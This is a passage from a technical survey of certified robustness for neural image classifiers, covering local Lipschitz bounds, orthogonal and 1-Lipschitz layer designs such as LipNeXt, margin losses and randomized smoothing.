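Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking is any defence, deliberate or accidental, that makes gradients useless to an attacker without making the network robust. Goodfellow's example uses a staircase function to round each pixel to one of 255 levels before the image enters an ordinary, fragile network. The rounding barely changes the image, so the network remains about as fragile as before. But the staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero and CLEVER gives the network a high robustness score.

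A staircase function has jumps, but CLEVER is meant only for Lipschitz functions, so Goodfellow made the function Lipschitz by replacing each jump with a short, steep ramp. The chance of sampling a point on a ramp can be made as small as desired by narrowing the ramps. They have to be very narrow for an image, because a sample reveals the steep slope if even one pixel lands on a ramp.

Goodfellow also argued that gradient masking can arise by accident, for example when sigmoid units saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER does not detect this, so a user who gets a high score cannot tell whether the network is robust or the method has failed.

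Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that they intend CLEVER for designers who know the network's internals. They avoid saturation in the softmax by computing gradients from the scores before it, and random sampling helps to escape small flat regions. Because the output of a staircase or similar layer is close to its input, they treat the layer as the identity when computing gradients, a technique taken from work on attacks. They still run the layer normally in the forward pass.

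The test used 100 ImageNet images and a 121-layer network, with two kinds of preprocessing that mask gradients. The masking did not inflate the score. With the runner-up class as the target, the score averaged 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 when colours were cut to 3 bits, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

This answers the staircase example, but Goodfellow had already accepted that CLEVER might work if the user knows what is masking the gradients and removes it. The reply gives no way to detect masking the user does not know about, and the scores that exceeded attack results show that CLEVER can fail even without a staircase. CLEVER is best treated as an estimate to compare with attacks, and it cannot replace a certificate.

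The reply also introduced a second version of the score that uses curvature. If γ is the margin, b the gradient norm at x and a the largest spectral norm of the Hessian in the ball, then a perturbation of length r leaves a margin of at least γ − br − ar²/2. The score is the r at which this bound reaches zero, again capped at R. Estimating a by sampling has the same weakness as before. On a CIFAR-10 network, the average scores against the runner-up class were similar, at 0.024 for the original version and 0.026 for the new one.

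### Computing the constant exactly

LipMIP, from Jordan and Dimakis, finds the exact local constant of a ReLU network by mixed-integer programming, which optimises a linear function under linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers. Each neuron gets a variable a that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. Suppose the neuron's input z lies between l and u throughout the region, where l is negative and u positive. The constraints

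l(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ ua

then force z to be at least 0 when a = 1 and at most 0 when a = 0. Further linear constraints reproduce the backward pass, in which each neuron multiplies the gradient by a. The solver then maximises the gradient norm over all inputs in the region.

This removes the main weakness of the formal constant, which lets each neuron's slope vary independently. Take the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x − 1). The network's slope is the number of active neurons, so its formal constant is 2. But the first neuron is active only when x > 0 and the second only when x < −1, so the solver finds that no input activates both and returns the true constant, 1.

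Jordan and Dimakis require the network to be in general position, which means roughly that its kinks do not coincide by accident. Without this condition, their program can return the wrong value. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, so its slope is 0 everywhere, but at x = 0 the constraints allow one neuron to count as active and the other as inactive, and the program would return 1. Almost every choice of weights avoids this problem, as well as the wrong slopes that software can compute at kinks.

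LipMIP handles the l1 and l-infinity norms, and stopping it early still gives a valid upper bound. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, describe it as practical only for networks with up to tens of neurons. It reached 192 neurons in the 60-second test by Nazarov and colleagues, but those networks were untrained.

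Another approach computes an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant and then checks whether the bound is exact. In *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023) compute the bound with a semidefinite program and use the program's dual to test for exactness. The program is too slow for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so they first construct a smaller network that gives the same outputs near the chosen input.

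### Propagating bounds through the Jacobian

Shi and colleagues gave up exactness to handle larger networks, including convolutional ones. Their method bounds the l-infinity constant in two passes. The forward pass finds a range for each neuron's input over the whole ball. The neuron's slope is 1 if this range is entirely positive and 0 if it is entirely negative. If the range contains zero, the neuron is unstable and its slope can be anything from 0 to 1.

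The backward pass follows the chain rule from the output towards the input, multiplying by weights and slopes. The difficulty is multiplying an uncertain derivative J by an uncertain slope. If J lies between −1 and 3, the product with any slope from 0 to 1 also lies between −1 and 3. RecurJac, an earlier method, passes on intervals like this, which discard the connection between the product and J. Shi and colleagues keep the connection by enclosing the product between two straight lines:

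(J − 3)/4 ≤ slope × J ≤ 3(J + 1)/4.

For example, if J is 0, the lines limit the product to between −0.75 and 0.75. When the next step adds or subtracts several such terms, their shared uncertainties can cancel.

If time allows, the program can tighten the result by branch and bound. It splits an unstable neuron into an active case and an inactive one, bounds each case and keeps the larger bound. The results were comparable to exact values on tiny networks and tighter than those of earlier approximate methods on larger ones.

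### ECLipsE-Gen-Local

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extended their layer-by-layer semidefinite method to the l2 constant around one input. Recall that the original ECLipsE carries a matrix M from layer to layer to record how the earlier layers have stretched the input. The new method also uses M to find out which neurons can change state. In a layer with weights W, the input to neuron i changes by at most

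r √( (W M⁻¹ Wᵀ)ᵢᵢ )

anywhere within distance r of the centre. The program runs the network once at the centre, adds and subtracts this amount for each neuron, and so gets a range for the neuron's input. The range limits the neuron's slope, and the program uses those limits to choose the layer's multipliers and compute the next M.

At x = 2, the ramp network's two neurons receive inputs of 2 and 1. With r = 0.9, each input can change by at most 0.9, so both neurons stay active with slope 1. The program can then merge the two weight matrices into their product, which is 0, and the bound is exact.

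Xu and Sivaranjani offer three variants. Acc, the most accurate, chooses its multipliers as ECLipsE does. Fast, the intermediate variant, solves a small semidefinite program for a single multiplier per layer. CF uses a formula like that of ECLipsE-Fast and resets positive lower limits on the slopes to 0 to make the formula work. A ReLU that is certain to stay active is then treated as unstable again, unless its whole layer is linear in the ball. All three variants give valid upper bounds in exact arithmetic, and the code checks each solver result against the matrix condition before using it.

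The experiments on large networks used random weights, five inputs and a ball of radius 1. With a one-hour limit, Acc gave results for networks as large as 70 layers of 100 neurons and 60 layers of 120, while GeoLIP crashed on 30 layers of 60 neurons. CF took almost no time. At 60 layers of 120 neurons, Acc's bound was more than a billion times smaller than one from LipSDP. But LipSDP bounded the global constant, and it had to split the network into blocks of ten layers and multiply their bounds. The ratio therefore mostly reflects how flat a deep random network can be near one input.

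Shrinking the ball is a better test of tightness. For a random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the gradient norm at the centre was 0.0015, and no valid bound can be lower. The product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰. Acc's bound fell sharply at a radius of 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both came close to the gradient norm for small enough balls.

On a trained network the improvement was much smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani used Fast on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, bounding the Lipschitz constant in balls around 20 sampled images, with radii from 1/256 to 1/2. The certified radii were on average 6.14 times those from the product bound. A global bound would have given part of this gain, since ECLipsE's global bound for a similar MNIST network was a third below the product bound.

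### Training with local bounds

Training can also make a network's local bounds smaller. In 2021 Yujia Huang and colleagues did this by capping each ReLU from above and learning the cap during training. A capped ReLU is flat at both ends, so more neurons have slope 0 throughout a given ball. These neurons can be left out of the weight matrices, and deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm. Apart from its constant, the ramp network is a capped ReLU with its cap at 1. If it is written as a single capped neuron, that neuron has slope 0 around x = 2, so removing it makes even the product bound 0 there.

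Linearity grafting replaces some unstable ReLUs with straight lines, whose slopes and offsets the network learns. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so a verifier does not have to approximate it. Tianlong Chen and colleagues introduced the technique in 2022 to reduce the number of unstable neurons. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, choose neurons to graft by their contribution to the local bound, measured as the width of the neuron's range times its largest outgoing weight. They start from an adversarially trained network, graft the chosen neurons and continue adversarial training. An optional penalty pushes the remaining unstable neurons towards slopes of 0 or 1.

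The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, with l-infinity perturbations of up to 2/255. A complete verifier checked the first 1,000 test images for up to 300 seconds each. Interval bound propagation (IBP) is a standard form of certified training, which minimises a proved upper bound on the worst-case loss. CTBench is a benchmark, and its tuned version of certified training gave the best result.

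| Training | Local constant | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Verified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 65.95 | 80.1 | 63.0 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial, with grafting and penalty | 16.63 | 71.1 | 56.4 | 52.0 |
| IBP | 20.82 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 49.5 |
| CTBench | not reported | 71.0 | 61.1 | 58.3 |

Grafting cut the local constant by three quarters and raised verified accuracy by 15 percentage points, but accuracy under attack fell by almost 7 points. Both changes were larger in a network with 17 million parameters, where verified accuracy rose from 0.2% to 51.4% and accuracy under attack fell from 74.1% to 55.8%.

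Replacing an unstable ReLU with a line of slope at most 1 can increase the true local constant, contrary to Han and Kim's theory. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x and has constant 1, but replacing its second ReLU with a line of slope 1 gives ReLU(x) + x, which has constant 2. The replacement never increases bounds that let each unstable slope vary freely between 0 and 1, because fixing one slope within that range cannot raise the maximum.

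The choice of neurons also mattered less than the theory suggests. Grafting the neurons with the lowest scores gave a local constant of 17.49 and a verified accuracy of 51.7%, almost the same as grafting those with the highest. On MNIST, Han and Kim's method reached a verified accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 95.3% for the original grafting. Their method's clearest advantage over certified training is speed. Without the penalty, training on CIFAR-10 took 39 minutes and gave a verified accuracy of 51.6%, while the CTBench method took 184 minutes to reach 58.3%.

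## How is a network built so that its Lipschitz constant is known?

Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a finished network is either slow or imprecise, so many researchers fix an upper bound on it before training starts. If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product bound is at most 1, and so is the true constant. Using 1 as the limit isn't restrictive, because multiplying the output by K turns a 1-Lipschitz network into a K-Lipschitz one. However, the true constant can be far below 1, which makes the certified radii valid but smaller than necessary. Most of the design work therefore goes into keeping the product bound close to the true constant.

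### Why orthogonal layers make the product bound tight

The product bound overestimates the Lipschitz constant when successive layers stretch different directions the most. An orthogonal matrix, a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than any other and all its singular values are 1. A chain of orthogonal matrices also preserves every length, so its product bound of 1 is exact.

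Kuang and colleagues prove a converse for chains of square matrices whose product is the identity. The product bound equals the true constant of 1 only if every matrix has condition number 1, meaning that its largest and smallest singular values are equal. In the earlier example, the first matrix doubles one coordinate and halves the other, and the second reverses this. Each has condition number 4, and the product bound is 4.

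Real networks also have activations, and layers that change the number of coordinates. For the latter, designers use matrices with orthonormal rows or columns, but these do not guarantee a tight bound. Dividing both weight matrices of the ramp network by √2, and rescaling the biases to match, makes them orthonormal. The product bound falls to 1, but the steepest slope falls to 1/2. A deeper network computes the original ramp without this loss:

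s(x) = 0.5 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

Every weight here is 1 or −1, so the product bound is 1, which is the true Lipschitz constant. This is the same function as before, written differently.

### Penalties, reparameterisations and constrained optimisers

Cisse and colleagues, who introduced Parseval networks in 2017, added a penalty to the loss for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the norm is the Frobenius norm and β sets the strength of the penalty. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty alone, with the right step size, replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). Each singular value σ becomes σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a value of 0.5 rises to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. This is a 1971 algorithm by Björck and Bowie for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. But each step on the classification loss pushes W away again, and nobody can afford to run the algorithm to convergence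 after every step. The trained matrices are only roughly orthogonal, and some singular values may exceed 1, so a certifier still has to bound every spectral norm.

A reparameterisation guarantees the limit by letting the optimiser change a matrix θ freely and computing the layer's weights from θ with a formula that always gives a permitted matrix. One such formula is the matrix exponential. For any square θ, the matrix A = θ − θᵀ is skew-symmetric, meaning that Aᵀ = −A. Its exponential,

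W = exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

is orthogonal, because Wᵀ = exp(−A), which is the inverse of W. With two coordinates, A has the rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and W is a rotation by t radians.

A program can compute only finitely many terms of the series. Stopping after A²/2 in the two-coordinate case gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of √(1 + t⁴/4), which is 1.118 at t = 1. The SOC layer (2021) applies a truncated series to convolutions. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that this truncation can make SOC layers exceed the limit.

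The Cayley transform, which Trockman and Kolter brought to these networks in 2021, replaces the infinite series with a matrix inversion:

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

I + A is always invertible because the eigenvalues of a skew-symmetric matrix are zero or imaginary, so I + A has no zero eigenvalue. Transposing W gives Wᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). These factors commute with those of W, so they cancel and WᵀW = I. In two dimensions, W is a rotation by 2 arctan(t), which can approach but never reach a half turn.

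Other formulas trade exact orthogonality or full generality for speed:

- AOL (2022) divides column i of θ by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. This keeps the spectral norm at or below 1, but the result is usually not orthogonal.
- SLL (2023) builds the activation into the layer, which computes x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b). In its simplest form, the diagonal matrix D holds AOL's row sums. The Jacobian is I minus a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so its own eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. An earlier layer, CPL (2022), uses the squared spectral norm of θ in place of D.
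- BRO, from Lai and colleagues, sets W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where V is a tall matrix of free parameters. W reverses every vector in the space spanned by V's columns and leaves perpendicular vectors alone, so it is exactly orthogonal. The matrix to invert is small if V has few columns. One BRO layer can't perform a quarter turn, because W is symmetric, but two in a row can.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that AOL, CPL and SLL layers are nearly orthogonal after training, although they aren't constrained to be.

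Convolutions need more care because making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. A Fourier transform turns a convolution with circular padding into a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency. The Cayley, BRO and LOT (2022) layers make each of those matrices orthogonal and then transform back. This requires two Fourier transforms and complex arithmetic in every layer. LOT also computes a matrix square root iteratively, which Lai and colleagues found could fail to give an orthogonal matrix even in 64-bit arithmetic.

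Other standard components can also raise the Lipschitz constant above the limit. Batch normalisation divides activations by their standard deviation, which can amplify them, so *LiST* (2026) uses a version that only subtracts the mean.

Another approach changes the optimiser, rather than the loss or the layer, so that every step leads from one orthogonal matrix to another. Brau and colleagues know of no such method that works directly on convolution kernels. LipNeXt, which has no convolutions, uses such an optimiser.

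### Why ReLU loses gradient norm

During backpropagation, a 1-Lipschitz layer can never lengthen the gradient. A ReLU layer usually shortens it, because every inactive neuron sets its entry to zero. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation, like ReLU, is 1-Lipschitz, never decreases and acts on each number separately. They proved that if such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network must be linear.

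Such a network therefore can't compute |x|. The usual formula, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two weight vectors of length √2, and shrinking both to length 1 gives |x|/2.

GroupSort, the activation that Anil and colleagues recommend, divides a layer's numbers into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin, and it turns (a, b) into the larger number followed by the smaller. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. MaxMin computes |x| in three steps with weight vectors of length 1:

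1. Map x to (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. Apply MaxMin, which gives (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. Take the dot product with (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives |x|.

Anil and colleagues compared activation functions by training networks to fit cones of slope 1 in many dimensions, using a score that reaches 1 when the network has the right shape. With 512 inputs and seven layers, ReLU scored 0.49, MaxMin 0.88 and sorting the whole layer 1.00, but full sorting is often harder to train. On MNIST, a ReLU network whose Lipschitz constant was capped at 10 reached a slope of only about 8, while a GroupSort network came closer to the limit. The ReLU network reached that slope by keeping many neurons active on most inputs, where those neurons behave linearly.

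A certificate falls short of the true distance to the boundary when the score changes more slowly than the Lipschitz bound allows between the input and the boundary. At x = 2, for example, the ramp network certifies a distance of only 0.5, although the boundary is 1.5 away. The score x − 0.5 gives the same decisions but has slope 1 everywhere, so it certifies the full 1.5. Brau and colleagues call a classifier whose score equals the distance to the boundary a signed distance classifier. It certifies the exact distance at every input, so no other method could certify a larger one.

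### Which functions can these networks approximate?

1-Lipschitz networks cannot approximate steeper functions, but ideally they could approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues proved a variant of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that gives a general test for this. On a closed and bounded set of inputs, a family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output if it meets two conditions. First, the pointwise maximum and minimum of any two functions in the family must also belong to it. Second, for any two inputs and any two target values no further apart than the inputs, some function in the family must take those values at those inputs.

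GroupSort networks can meet the first condition by running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs. Combining the networks stacks their first weight matrices without changing any row, so the proof limits each row separately. For l2 inputs, it caps the length of every row of the first matrix and the sum of absolute values in every row of the later ones. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) also uses the row-length norm. The proof fails if the limit applies to spectral norms, because stacking two matrices of spectral norm 1 can give one of norm √2. Anil and colleagues left open the spectral-norm case, which most certified networks use.

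Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, proved that even ReLU networks can approximate every such function if they are residual, meaning that each layer adds a correction to its input. Their layers have the same form as CPL:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2.

If W is the single row (−1/√2, 1/√2), b = 0 and τ = 2, this layer turns (x₁, x₂) into the larger number followed by the smaller, which is MaxMin. The theorem of Anil and colleagues doesn't apply, because the layer as a whole doesn't act on each number separately.

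The theorem sets no limit on the norm of the first linear map, which takes the input to the hidden layers, and covers only those networks that turn out to be 1-Lipschitz. Real implementations limit this map to norm 1, and the theorem does not show that they can still approximate the same functions. Murari and colleagues therefore give a second design that limits every part explicitly and inserts extra linear maps between the residual layers. Every network of this design is 1-Lipschitz, and a width of d + 3 is enough for d inputs, or 3,075 for a CIFAR-10 image. The depth can be arbitrarily large.

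These theorems cover functions that output a single score, which is enough for two classes. Anil and colleagues extended their result to several scores, but only under the l-infinity norm. Murari and colleagues can approximate several scores under l2, but with networks whose Lipschitz constants may exceed 1. As far as Brau and colleagues know, there is therefore no such theorem for certifiable l2 classifiers with more than two classes.

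### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have tiny margins, and its certificates are then valid but useless. For L = 1 under l2, the prediction is certified at radius ε if the margin M exceeds √2·ε. In training, M is the true class's score minus the best rival's, so it is negative when the network is wrong. The simplest suitable loss is the hinge loss,

max(0, √2·ε − M),

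which is zero once the margin reaches its target. The loss of Tsuzuku and colleagues is a smooth alternative. It subtracts √2·ε from the true class's score and then computes the usual cross-entropy. Later versions also divide the scores by a temperature, which is equivalent to changing the Lipschitz constant.

Leino and colleagues' 2021 method, GloRo, adds an extra class that stands for abstaining. Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2·Lε, so the top class scores higher exactly when the prediction is certified at radius ε. In the earlier example with top scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and L = 1, the certified radius was 0.99. The extra class scores 2.31 at ε = 0.5, which is below 3.0, but 3.01 at ε = 1, so the network abstains. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all K + 1 classes, which rewards predictions that are both correct and certified. GloRo does not need 1-Lipschitz layers, because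 L is part of the loss and training keeps it small.

EMMA (2023) raises the scores of the rival classes by amounts that depend on the example, then computes the cross-entropy. According to Brau and colleagues, this requires a large radius against the rival that is close instead of against all classes equally.

Logit annealing, from Lai and colleagues, puts less weight on examples whose margins are already large. They argue that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to raise every margin, so it should not use any on examples that are already certified. An earlier method subtracted a multiple of the margin from the loss, but they found that this term's gradient changes abruptly and can dominate training.

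### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to make 1-Lipschitz networks much larger. Earlier designs rarely exceeded a few hundred million parameters, and their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt has up to two billion parameters. It saves computation by using an optimiser that keeps the weights orthogonal and by replacing convolutions with shifts.

Let X be an orthogonal weight matrix, G the gradient of the loss with respect to X, and η the learning rate. An ordinary step, X − ηG, would destroy orthogonality. LipNeXt instead computes the skew-symmetric matrix S = ½(XᵀG − GᵀX) and updates

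X ← X exp(−(η/2)S).

The exponential is orthogonal, and so is its product with X. In practice, LipNeXt adapts the step sizes with a version of Adam, a common optimiser. (The published pseudocode omits the step that makes the exponent skew-symmetric, without which the update would not preserve orthogonality.)

Each LipNeXt update is small, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough. SOC can't truncate the series as early, because it applies the exponential to the parameters themselves, which are not small. LipNeXt stops after the squared term if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05. The formula for the truncated rotation implies that such a step stretches no vector by more than about 2 parts in 10 million. These small errors accumulate over many steps, so once per epoch LipNeXt replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without that correction, certified robust accuracy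 on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

LipNeXt also averages its weights over time, which many optimisers do to stabilise training. The average of two orthogonal matrices is usually not orthogonal, so LipNeXt instead returns to an earlier matrix every few steps and applies half of the movement since then.

LipNeXt shifts some channels of the image by one pixel to combine information from neighbouring pixels. It moves a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. Hu and colleagues justify this with a theorem about convolutions that act on a single channel with circular padding. Such a convolution preserves length only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign.

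The proof assumes without justification that an inequality is an equality, and the theorem is false for very small images. For example, on a 3-by-3 image, a kernel with one row of (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) and zeros elsewhere also preserves length. But the theorem holds for any k-by-k kernel if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide and high, which covers the usual small kernels on all but the tiniest images.

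A full block computes

σ(M Rᵀ shift(R(X + p)) + b),

where X is now the block's input, M and R are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, and p is a learned pattern that tells the network where each pixel is. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Its slope is always 1 or −1, so it preserves gradient norm, and with half the channels it is as expressive as MaxMin. The shifts matter most. Without them, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel gave 79.0%.

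The table shows how 1-Lipschitz and related networks have progressed on CIFAR-10 without extra training data, using figures that Hu and colleagues collected. LiResNet, an earlier network from the same group, estimates each block's Lipschitz constant by power iteration and penalises the product of these estimates. BRONet combines BRO layers with logit annealing.

| Network | Year | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
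|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 |
| SOC | 2021 | 27 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 36.3 |
| CPL | 2022 | 236 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 |
| SLL | 2023 | 236 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 83 | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, small | 2026 | 64 | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
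| LipNeXt, large | 2026 | 256 | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |

At similar size, LipNeXt improves on BRONet by only 0.6 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 but by 3.4 points at 108/255. AOL and SLL remain ahead at the larger radius, though their clean accuracy is considerably lower.

Extra training images generated by a diffusion model made a bigger difference than any change of layer. They raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 70.6% to 78.3%. With the same extra data, networks of 59 to 83 million parameters built with seven different kinds of layer all scored between 76.4% and 78.3%. LipNeXt reached 81.7%, with 92.7% clean accuracy, but it used 512 million parameters. Generated data has diminishing returns, however. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

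On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt, with two billion parameters and no generated training data, reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The earlier BRONet, with 86 million parameters, certified 37.6% at that radius without generated data and 40.7% with it. A separate LipNeXt trained for radius 1 reached 41.0% clean and 22.4% certified accuracy, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for a much smaller LiResNet. As of December 2026, LipNeXt's results appear to be the best published for Lipschitz certificates.

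LipNeXt is fast for its size. A model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, while the far smaller BRONet took 10.5. One reason is that LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit format, but Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of its Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt keeps improving as it becomes wider or deeper, but their results support this more strongly for width than for depth. On 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the width from 1,024 to 4,096 raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Quadrupling the depth from 32 to 128 blocks raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%, and 64 blocks gave 26.9%.

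### Training with the plain product bound

Kuang and colleagues question whether specialised layers are necessary. They let the spectral norms vary from layer to layer and add a penalty, μK, to the loss, where K is the product bound. Every 200 steps they multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the largest constant they will accept, so μ grows while K is above L* and shrinks while it is below. They expect the penalty to make the bound tight, because a large network can usually lower its product bound without much change to the function it computes.

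They also replace ReLU with an activation that maps each number x to the pair (cos x, sin x). As x changes, this point moves around a circle at speed 1, so the activation preserves gradient norm just as GroupSort does. It also makes biases unnecessary. Since

sin(x + b) = cos b · sin x + sin b · cos x,

the next layer's weights can do the work of the bias b. Two neurons that cancel because of their biases then have weights that visibly cancel, and the product bound takes this into account. A trainable scale for each neuron lets the network find the rescaling that gives the smallest bound.

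They compared this method on MNIST with AOL, CPL, SLL and Sandwich, a layer that satisfies LipSDP's condition by construction. The networks had hidden layers of 100 neurons, and the limit L* was set to ten values from 10 to 100. CPL had the lowest training loss at the three smallest values, up to 16.7, and the new method had the lowest at the other seven. The product penalty with ordinary ReLUs also had a lower loss than all four specialised layers at the three largest values. At L* = 10, however, its loss was six times that of the sine-cosine network, so the new activation matters most when the limit is strict.

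This is weak evidence about certification. At L* = 100 every method's training loss was below 10⁻⁵, so the differences hardly matter in practice. Test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method at every bound. Kuang and colleagues did not report certified accuracy or test BRO, LipNeXt or any network close to LipNeXt's size.

The results on autoencoders are more convincing. An autoencoder compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. Each network had to be 1-Lipschitz in a norm learned during training. When compressing to 32 numbers, principal component analysis, the best purely linear method, gave a reconstruction error of 17.24 (in thousandths). None of the specialised layers, including MaxMin and full sorting, did meaningfully better, but the sine-cosine network reached 13.28. It was also the best at the other four sizes tested, with errors 12% to 24% below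 those of principal component analysis.

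## How does averaging over random noise make a classifier smooth?

Randomized smoothing runs an ordinary classifier on many noisy copies of an input and returns the label that gets the most votes. Unlike LipNeXt and similar networks, which are smooth because their weights are constrained, it puts no constraint on the network. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so the vote shares change slowly even if the classifier's own predictions change abruptly. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved the first robustness guarantee for this method, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the tightest possible one for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

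### From votes to a radius

Let f be the base classifier, which can be any function that returns a label. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give to x + ε, where ε adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label as the candidate.
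2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. Compute a lower bound p on the candidate's true probability, using a method that overestimates it at most 0.1% of the time.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If σ is 0.5 and the top class has probability 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. Estimating the probability from samples reduces the certified radius to 0.63 with 90,000 votes out of 100,000, and to about 0.38 with 90 out of 100.

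Even a unanimous vote cannot prove that the probability is 1. If all 100,000 copies get the same label, p is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore need many more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify.

### Why this is a Lipschitz method

Averaging over Gaussian noise turns a classifier's output, which jumps between labels, into a Lipschitz function. Let p(x) be the probability that the base classifier f gives a particular label to x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) prove in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz in the l2 norm for any base classifier, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

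For the proof, suppose x moves in some direction, and let Z be the noise in that direction divided by σ. The probability p then rises at a rate of 1/σ times the average of Z·1[f(x + ε) is the label], where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. For a given p, this average is largest if f returns the label exactly where Z is largest, which is on one side of a flat boundary. This largest average is φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), where φ is the standard normal density. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so by the chain rule φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) cancels and Φ⁻¹(p(x)) rises at a rate of at most 1/σ.

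The probability p is also Lipschitz, with a constant of about 0.4/σ, because φ never exceeds 0.4. Salman and colleagues give a constant twice as large, which is valid but loose. In the example, p can fall at a rate of at most 0.8, so it takes a distance of at least 0.50 to fall from 0.9 to 0.5, which certifies a radius of 0.50. The transformed score certifies 0.64 because it accounts for p changing more slowly when it is far from one half.

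Cohen and colleagues' radius follows in the usual way. A perturbation δ lowers the top class's transformed score by at most ‖δ‖/σ and raises any rival's by at most the same amount. If their probabilities are p_A and p_B, the two cannot meet within

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and this becomes σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The program uses the two-class formula even when there are more classes, because no other class can have a probability above 1 − p_A.

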